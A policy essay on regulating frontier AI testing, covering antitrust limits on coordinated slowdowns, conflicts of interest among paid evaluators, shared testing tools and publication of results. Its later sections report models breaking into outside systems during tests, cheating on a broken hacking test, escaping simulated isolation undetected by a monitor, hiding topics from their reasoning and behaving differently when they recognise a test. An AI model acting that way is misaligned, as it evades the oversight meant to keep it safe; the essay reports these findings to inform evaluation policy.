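Suppose three developers plan to release better models in March but agree to wait until September. Their customers have to use older models for six more months, and none of the three has to worry that the others will overtake it. The developers could argue that they used the time to fix dangerous flaws, but they could not simply argue that competition itself is unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

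A developer can still delay its own model without consulting anyone, and competitors can jointly ask Congress for a law that makes them all wait. Because a delay required by law is not a private agreement, mandatory testing avoids much of the legal problem, provided that a public authority sets the waiting period and the companies do not agree among themselves to extend it.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may prevent useful cooperation as well as harmful agreements. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether a plan is lawful, but an answer often takes months, according to the national security publication Just Security. Companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any start-up. If the members warn only each other about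 a new attack, smaller developers will have weaker safeguards for longer. An antitrust exemption should therefore require companies to share urgent warnings with every developer at risk.

### The dispute over an exemption

Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks and wrote that coordinating the pace of development would require one. Altman's position was that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver to work on safety. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Associated Press, via Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including those by Amodei and Altman.

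To win, the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Several executives who each say in public that slower development would be safer may just share an opinion. Amodei's request suggests that Anthropic thought it could not lawfully make such an agreement yet. But companies can reach an understanding without signing anything. The claim would be more plausible if evidence showed that several of them postponed models soon after the statements without a safety reason of their own. The lawsuit may make executives more reluctant to discuss real dangers in public.

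FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration later dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

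A private slowdown would do little to protect the leading developers from competition if it did not bind outsiders. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American models, and a pause by American developers would help such competitors catch up. The leading developers could still gain by spending less on competing with each other. But they would gain much more if the government enforced the pause against everyone, because no entrant could then release a model good enough to overtake them.

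Congress has considered narrower antitrust exemptions. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information and help each other counter security risks such as the theft of American models, the use of those models as weapons, and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their answers.

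*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026) describes several safeguards in the bill. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proving that the exemption covered it. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption, according to Representative George Whitesides's office.

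Even so, protecting models against distillation has commercial as well as security benefits, because it makes expensive models harder for cheaper competitors to copy. The bill seems much less useful for an agreement to delay a model that might escape its developer's control, since the risks in the summary mostly involve foreign adversaries. An earlier proposal by Representative Bob Latta, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have gone further by covering talks held exclusively to coordinate strategies for reducing security risks through delay.

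The companies may not need a new exemption for most safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts about a coordinated slowdown, and they considered whether safety cooperation fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from enforcement agencies. Guidance would be enough for the first two rows of the table, where the law is already fairly permissive. It would do little to protect companies that wanted to agree on release dates, because private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue.

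Thomas thinks the president could offer some protection without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The resulting body would be exempt from antitrust liability and could write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve. Thomas expects the first participants to gain an advantage in setting norms that would probably last. He counts this as an incentive to join, but it also creates a risk of capture, because the founders could write tests that suit their own models before later entrants had a vote.

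If Congress gives a self-regulatory organization the power to slow development, as Hassabis suggests, its members should not control that power. The supervisor could order a slowdown after publishing its reasons, for a fixed period, and only for models more capable than those already on sale. Developers that were behind could then keep releasing models until they caught up, so the order would limit the danger without protecting the leaders from competition.

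## Private evaluators: who licenses, chooses and pays them

Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code of Practice all rely on private evaluators. Private firms can pay industry salaries without public money, and several firms may invent better tests than one agency would. But a developer can replace a private evaluator it dislikes, which it can't do with a self-regulatory organisation, so it may choose a lenient one.

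### Regulation as a market

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have developed the idea of regulatory markets over several years. They argue that legislatures struggle to turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements, and that if legislatures leave the job to industry, companies end up making decisions about acceptable risk that voters should control. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government set the outcome it wants, license private regulators that can show they achieve it, and audit them afterwards. Every company covered by the law would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

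The outcome may be a number, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI system approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars. The private regulator works out how to achieve it. For banks, it might build software that continually samples their transactions. Hadfield and Clark think that AI regulation needs such tools and that the public sector is unlikely to build them. They don't expect the approach to work everywhere.

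Anthropic would be one of the customers in such a market, so Clark has an interest in how it works. But he and Hadfield first released the proposal in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, when Clark worked at OpenAI.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. If a government-authorised private body certifies that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer is protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models. For example, a hospital could not sue a certified developer if a criminal misused the developer's model to shut down the hospital's computers. Ball favours overseeing companies rather than individual models because developers update their models almost weekly.

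An entrant could avoid the cost of Ball's scheme by staying out, but it would then face lawsuits from which certified incumbents were protected. The hospital would also lose its best chance of compensation, since criminals can rarely pay. The scheme benefits the public only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have, which depends on how strict the private bodies are.

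### How competition for clients lowers standards

Suppose two licensed evaluators each charge $5 million. In 30% of its assessments, the strict one finds a problem that delays release by 30 days, while the lenient one does so in 10%. The $10 billion developer in the earlier example loses about $164 million in sales during such a delay, so its expected loss is $49 million with the strict evaluator and $16 million with the lenient one. It would save money by hiring the lenient evaluator even if the strict one charged nothing.

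The strict evaluator then loses the client, which could be a fifth of the market because there are only about five frontier developers. The evaluator can keep its standards and shrink, or drop the tests that cause the most delays. If it drops them, the lenient evaluator loses its advantage and has a reason to drop some of its own. This can happen without anyone asking for a favourable result, and staff at both firms may sincerely believe they are cutting unnecessary work.

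Competition can also raise standards if the developer's customers or insurers reward a strict assessment. This is more likely for risks to the customer, such as a leak of the customer's data, than for risks to other people, such as a biological attack. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to keep private regulators honest, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". A useful safeguard in a scheme like Ball's would be to end a developer's legal protection when its certifier loses its licence, because developers would then avoid certifiers that seemed likely to lose theirs.

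### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Starting in 1996, after a court directive, certain highly polluting plants there hired private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. By 2009 the auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

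Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the measurements at a random 20% of the audited sites. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

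Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change relative to the differences between plants. The reduction was concentrated in water pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors.

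The researchers changed several things at once, so the main comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. The repeat measurements may have caused much of the improvement, and a legislature that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller one.

The incentive to please a paying client should be at least as strong in AI, where there are fewer clients and each is worth more. Repeat measurement is harder to apply to AI because two competent evaluators can get different scores if one writes better prompts, whereas two competent chemists who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A repeat test therefore needs the same model version, tools and computing budget. A regulator could also check evaluators by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it, much as airports test screeners with fake weapons.

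There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could repeat part of every assessment. Repeating only 20% of them, which meant dozens of checks in Gujarat, would mean one check among five developers.

The effect on pollution may not carry over to AI. The plants reported to a regulator that could punish them, so an honest audit gave them a reason to clean up. An honest evaluation of an AI model might change nothing if officials can't act on it.

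### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance of a national fall in house prices, so payment was not the only cause. But the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found evidence in 2011 that competition lowered standards. As a third agency, Fitch, won more business in corporate bonds, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Regulators had made the problem worse by requiring many investors to hold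 highly rated securities, so issuers needed the rating whether or not anyone trusted it. A law that makes developers hire an evaluator would create the same kind of demand.

Boeing shows what can happen when the examiner works for the company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification on its behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. During development Boeing gave the software much more control over the tail, and some of the government engineers responsible for certification did not learn of the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which the software reacted to false readings, killed 346 people. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees authorised to act for the agency had perceived undue pressure. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the government's control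 over who could act for it. The same danger exists in AI if a developer changes a model after its evaluation and the evaluators do not know. Amodei's aviation-style plan at least gives the testing to a third party.

### Who chooses under the current rules

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the choice of an outside evaluator to the developer. A developer that finds no qualified evaluator can go without one, but only if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. The European AI Office could prevent this by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and asking them why they declined.

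According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Virginia has ordered officials to study whether a system of government-licensed private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), would be feasible. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits.

The FRONTIER Act would create such a system nationally. For its middle tier, a yearly audit would check only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. For the top tier, an IVO would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which is a much more demanding test because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

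The U.S. House bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, which is the kind of judgement Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make. The Commerce Department could narrow the IVO's discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

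An IVO would work in the following steps:

1. It gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, including models that the developer uses only internally.
2. It reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften a report before officials see it.
3. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that is adequate.
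4. If new abilities or changes to a model undermine an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
5. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

The fourth step would help prevent a repeat of what happened at Boeing, provided the developer tells the IVO about the changes. The fifth gives an honest report real consequences.

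The bill is weaker on who chooses and pays the IVO. Each developer "shall retain" its IVO, which means the developer does both. For compliance audits, the bill forbids the developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Its section on IVOs has no such payment rule and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even that rule would only partly solve the problem, because an IVO paid $10 million a year regardless of its findings would still lose that income if the developer replaced it.

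Defenders of the bill rely on the threat of losing a licence. Fathom, which promotes independent verification and where Ball was a fellow, argues that competing IVOs will improve their methods while the government removes those whose work "does not hold up in the field". Under the bill, an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

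But disasters are too rare to expose a careless IVO in time. Suppose a lenient IVO's clients have a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, four times the chance among a strict IVO's clients. After five years, the lenient IVO still has a 90% chance of a clean record. Officials would have to find its mistakes by testing the models again. The bill lets the government order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it does not make them mandatory or require a different IVO to carry them out.

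The bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This removes one reason to be careful. But a single $1 billion claim would bankrupt any specialist evaluator, and without some protection only very large firms might enter the business. A cap on damages would preserve more of the incentive to be careful than near-total immunity does.

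Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow. The July bill would come closest to the Gujarat system if it guaranteed access and had the government assign IVOs.

The July bill already requires access to whatever is "reasonably necessary", but a developer and its IVO could argue for months about what that means. A real guarantee would list the essentials in advance, such as a version of the model without safeguards and a minimum number of weeks to test it. The penalty also needs to be large enough to deter violations. The bill's maximum is $1 million a day for each violation, while a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $27 million a day.

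If the government assigned IVOs, a developer could not reward a lenient one by rehiring it. But officials could assign the harshest IVO to a company they disliked, a serious concern after the unexplained restrictions on Anthropic in June. Gujarat addressed this problem with a lottery. The department could exclude any IVO with a conflict of interest, draw one of the rest at random for a fixed term of perhaps two years, and pay it from compulsory fees.

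### The evaluators available now

A licensing system would probably begin with organisations that already test frontier models. The best known is METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. It also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from frontier developers, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Other evaluators, such as the security company Irregular, sell their services to developers. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients.

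Developers can influence even an evaluator that refuses their money, because they set the terms of access. When METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not true of its other reports. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but protecting them does not require a veto over the whole text. A contract could let the developer remove specific secrets while the evaluator kept control of its conclusions.

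Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

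METR's reply about the dates answers the suspicion that Christiano's seat influenced the investigation, unless the two sides were already discussing his appointment during the investigation. The argument about expertise explains why close ties are common, but the conflict remains. Evaluators could deal with much of it by disclosing these ties at the start and excluding the people involved from the final judgement.

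Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe. An evaluator whose colleagues and donors all expect a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as alarming, whereas one close to a developer may be too lenient. These biases may not cancel out, and one organisation could have both.

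Shared beliefs are a poor reason to disqualify anyone, since most people who choose to work on the dangers of AI probably do so because they think the dangers are real. It would be better for a second evaluator, with different funders and a different background, to repeat the most important tests. If it gets the same result, the first evaluator's beliefs matter much less. Booz Allen might suit this role, but commercial experience doesn't guarantee a better test. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit questions such as how often a model writes insecure code.

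Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rival developers have the expertise and a strong incentive to find flaws, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate those flaws and to copy what they see. Few developers would give their main competitors an unreleased model.

### Could licensing shut out new evaluators?

The history of credit ratings is a reason for concern. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise agencies whose ratings would count for regulatory purposes, starting with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. It recognised only four more over the next 25 years, without publishing clear criteria, and mergers brought the number back to three. Agencies needed wide market acceptance to be recognised, but this acceptance was hard to gain while their ratings did not count. Congress opened up the process in 2006 and several new agencies registered,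 but the original three still issue more than 90% of ratings.

A new AI evaluator could face the same trap. Before licensing an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, an official would have to find every part of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. An evaluator that has never had access to a frontier model would struggle to show this, and without a licence it might never get access. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on licences. If established evaluators or developers filled those panels, they could end up advising on whether to license their future competitors or examiners.

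The bill does let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, so a new firm with five experts on biological weapons could build a record without a full licence. But the specialist has to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and it depends on an established IVO to hire it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on barriers to entry and IVOs' independence, which should at least alert Congress if the market is closed to new firms.

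Slow administration could do as much harm as strict criteria. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, lists the many rules that the new under secretary would have to write, although the bill does little more than provide for that official's appointment. The licensing rules are due within 180 days. If the office has too few staff, it may license two or three well-known organisations and leave other applicants waiting.

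The market may be too small for many competitors even if licences are easy to get. The bill's top tier would probably contain only about half a dozen developers. If each paid $10 million a year, IVOs would share $60 million. Thomas expects each specialist in an industry-funded body to cost $1 million a year, and at that rate $60 million would pay for 60 people, or three IVOs with 20 each. With a fourth IVO, each would have only 15, which may be too few to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

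Making it easier for new IVOs to enter the market is also risky while developers choose their own, because each new licence gives developers another chance to find a lenient one. Having the government assign IVOs would reduce this risk. Officials could then give promising newcomers provisional licences, reserve a share of assignments for them, and have an established IVO repeat their early tests. A newcomer would win further work by finding problems that the established IVO missed.

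## Shared testing tools and facilities

Preparing a safety test accounts for much of its cost. Sharing that cost among developers and evaluators would make a testing law less burdensome for small developers and let new evaluators start without building everything themselves. But whoever supplies a shared test gains influence over every developer that takes it.

### What developers and evaluators can share

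Test software is the easiest thing to share. UK AISI built Inspect for its own evaluations and made it public in May 2024. Inspect gives a model a task and tools such as a command line, scores the result and keeps a full log. Different evaluators can therefore run the same test on different models and compare scores. A companion library offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and UK AISI released a new version on 23 November 2026.

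Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments use it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The British government funds UK AISI's work on Inspect, which anyone can use for free. If a later government cut the funding, users could maintain the code themselves.

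Evaluators also need a secure place to run untrusted code, a record of every request they send to a developer's model, and enough computing power to host large models. Most teams build all this from scratch. The playbook describes how UK AISI does it and links to the code where possible.

Specialist staff and secure laboratories are harder to share, but few start-ups could afford their own. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for frontier AI. A small developer could then have its model tested for classified dangers without building a laboratory or hiring staff with security clearances.

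Question sets can be shared as well. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members, runs a benchmark called AILuminate. It gives a model more than 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories and checks the answers for unsafe content, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons is a non-profit classed under American tax law as a business association, and it invites outside funding.

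AILuminate measures how a model responds to harmful requests, not whether it could take over a computer network. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned a "Good" or "Very Good" rating in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. A buyer who saw only the rating for normal use could easily be misled.

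Singapore's AI Verify helps companies check their AI systems against principles such as fairness, robustness and transparency. Its developer is a foundation wholly owned by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to MLCommons, the framework is aligned with those of the EU, the OECD and NIST, so a company may be able to reuse some of its work in several countries. In a 2025 pilot, the foundation paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 testing firms. In its *Challenge Report* (2026), IMDA describes itself as an economic developer as well as a regulator. An agency that has to promote AI companies may hesitate to publish a test that they do badly on.

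The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. As passed in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one by August 2026, alone or jointly with other countries. Small firms based in the EU get priority and pay nothing except exceptional costs. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, though it remains liable for harm to others. At the end, it gets a report it can use to help show compliance.

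These terms are generous, but they mainly help companies that build products, such as software for screening job applicants. Spain opened its sandbox early and chose 12 high-risk systems for the first round. An entrant that trains a frontier model needs legal advice less than it needs secure computing and hacking tests, and a national sandbox may have neither.

### When sharing helps an entrant

Let F be the cost of building a test, v the cost of running it on one developer's models, and n the number of developers that use it. A developer that builds its own test pays F + v. If all n developers split the building cost equally, each pays F/n + v and saves F(1 − 1/n).

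Suppose F is $4 million and v is $1 million, for a total of $5 million as in the earlier examples. Five developers share the test. Three have yearly revenue of $10 billion, one has $500 million and one has $20 million. The table shows what each would pay, with the cost as a share of revenue in brackets.

| Yearly revenue | Builds its own test | Equal split of F | F split by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
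| $20 million | $5 million (25%) | $1.8 million (9%) | $1.0 million (5%) |
| $500 million | $5 million (1%) | $1.8 million (0.36%) | $1.1 million (0.21%) |
| $10 billion | $5 million (0.05%) | $1.8 million (0.018%) | $2.3 million (0.023%) |

Splitting the cost equally saves every developer $3.2 million, which is 16% of revenue for the smallest and 0.03% for the largest. Splitting it by revenue saves the smallest even more, and the largest still pay less than half of what their own tests would cost.

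Sharing helps an entrant most when a test is expensive to build and cheap to run. If a test cost $1 million to build (F) and $4 million for each developer to run (v), five developers splitting the building cost equally would each pay $4.2 million, only 16% less than the $5 million each would pay alone. Attacks on a model's safeguards probably have a cost structure closer to this example. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release, and they would have to repeat much of that work on another company's model.

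The formula also assumes that nobody has a test yet. An incumbent that has already built one saves much less by joining, so it may try to persuade the others to adopt its own test, which would give its models an advantage. A public body could reduce this advantage by accepting tasks from every developer and excluding each developer's own tasks when scoring its models.

### Separating standards, tools and evaluation

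Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing testing into standards, tools and evaluation, each with its own organisation and source of money. AI companies could pay for testing equipment but not for standards. An engineering body such as MLCommons could build and maintain the tools for every evaluator, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

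The companies could also lend engineers to build the tools. A small group in the intelligence community would help improve the tests by supplying information about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

This plan uses industry money where bias should be easiest to detect, since outsiders can inspect open-source code. But tools are difficult to separate from standards. The first version of AILuminate graded a model by comparing its unsafe answers with those of reference models, which MLCommons chose from the best open models with 15 billion parameters or fewer. Every developer would have received a better grade if the reference models had been less safe. A short time limit in a hacking test can also make a model look safer, because a model that fails in an hour might succeed in a day.

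Industry funding could also influence which tools exist. Developers might pay for a test of whether a model leaks customers' data but neglect to fund tests for models they use only internally. A serious danger could then go unmeasured even if every available test were accurate.

Industry-funded tools could bias the tests, although much less than industry-written standards would. The standards organisation could limit the problem by choosing which tools to build and setting their time limits and scoring rules. Developers should pay into a common fund, so that none can sponsor only the tools it likes. Governments can also pay for tools themselves, as Britain does with Inspect.

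The standards organisation would need a large enough budget to check the tools. If developers spent $100 million a year on tools and the standards organisation had $5 million, its staff would probably have to accept many of the engineers' choices. Nguyen and colleagues concede that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. The evaluators they suggest also have financial ties. The Center for Democracy & Technology has accepted donations from technology companies, and RAND has taken money for AI research from Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism.

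In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) prefers a public alternative to Hassabis's industry-funded body, which he criticises for placing "the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Taylor helped set up the American testing programme in 2023 and now runs an AI company. He wants CAISI to publish standard tests, starting with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material. Federal agencies could then require the results from their AI suppliers, which would give an unknown developer a recognised way to prove itself to a very large customer.

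Taylor also wants evaluators to work inside the developers' teams, which the 2023 programme had neither the money nor the access to do. Evaluators would learn far more this way than from a test at the end of development. But other staff should make the final judgement, as with engineers borrowed from industry.

### Leaked questions and shared mistakes

A developer that obtains the questions in a test of safeguards can train its model to refuse those particular requests, making the model look safer than it is. MLCommons tries to prevent this by publishing practice prompts and keeping the official ones hidden. When it launched its AILuminate benchmark, developers had not seen the official prompts or the model that scored the answers. However, a developer that runs its model on its own servers during a test may be able to read the questions in its logs.

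Taylor responds to the objection that public tests help people evade them, citing cryptography, where NIST earns trust by developing standards in the open. This is a good argument for publishing a safety test's methods, but not for publishing every question. A good encryption method stays secure when attackers know how it works, as long as they don't have the key, and the questions in a safety test are more like the key.

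Leaks also reduce the savings from sharing. Suppose a developer's private test costs $4 million to build and lasts two years, which works out to $2 million a year. If five developers share a test and its questions leak after six months, they have to spend $8 million a year on new ones, or $1.6 million each. Each developer then saves 20% on building costs, compared with 80% if the shared test also lasted two years.

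A mistake in a shared test can be worse than a leak because it may affect every result in the same way. Suppose five models all have a dangerous ability, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If each developer uses an independent test, one model passes on average, but the other results would probably lead officials to retest it. If all five developers share a single test, there is a 20% chance that every model passes and officials see no reason to retest any of them.

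*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems, all during tests built by the same evaluation partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records found only three of the cases.

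A setup error once made one of UK AISI's hacking tests impossible to solve. The model being tested was so persistent in trying to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. If other evaluators had copied the test without noticing the error, every model would have failed it, and officials might have concluded that none was dangerous.

Outside checks can catch some of these errors. The UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, worked with MLCommons participants on a way to rate the reliability of benchmarks. Evaluators can also share the software but write two separate sets of tasks. If the tasks account for $1 million of the $4 million building cost, a second set adds only $200,000 for each of five developers. Both sets would still depend on the same software, so someone should occasionally repeat an important test with different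 software.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a hidden, correctly built test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the findings.

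Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it suspects a test, but UK AISI found that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has not measured how often they leave topics out without being told to.

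Records of a model's actions may not be enough either. UK AISI asked models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

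A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

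OpenAI benefits if people believe that tests make models look less safe than they are. But the experiment suggests that evaluators should examine what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it recognises one. Developers do not always report this effect. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe.

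Models may recognise public tests more easily, because they can learn the tests' format and typical scenarios from their training data. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. A public registry of approved open-weight models would therefore need tests that closely resemble ordinary use.

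Developers could base such tests on records of what their customers ask models to do. This would favour incumbents, which have far more customers than new entrants. A public body could instead commission realistic scenarios and share them with every evaluator, without giving developers the final versions.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests are still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing permission to operate them. Developers can share monitoring software, but each still has to investigate its own alerts and incidents. That work adds to v, the cost in the formula that sharing does not reduce, so an entrant would save a smaller fraction of its total safety costs.

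## Public access to evaluation results

Publishing evaluation results could limit regulatory capture by letting people outside the testing system check the work of those inside it. Supporters expect outsiders to check the regulator, rivals to challenge passes that were too lenient, buyers to compare models, and new developers to learn from other companies' tests. These uses need different information, some of which is dangerous to publish.

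### Five levels of openness

Suppose a model takes over a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts. The table shows what the evaluator could make public.

| Level | In this example | Main benefit | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the test | The evaluator tested the model for hacking in May | Outsiders notice when a developer skips a test | May reveal an unannounced model |
| Method | Ten attempts of an hour each, with ordinary hacking tools | Experts can criticise the test and entrants can copy it | Developers can train models to suit the test |
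| Summary result | Six successes | Buyers can compare models | Misleads if other developers ran a different test |
| Raw data | Every command the model gave | Rivals and scientists can check the scoring | Criminals can copy the attacks, and rivals may learn trade secrets |
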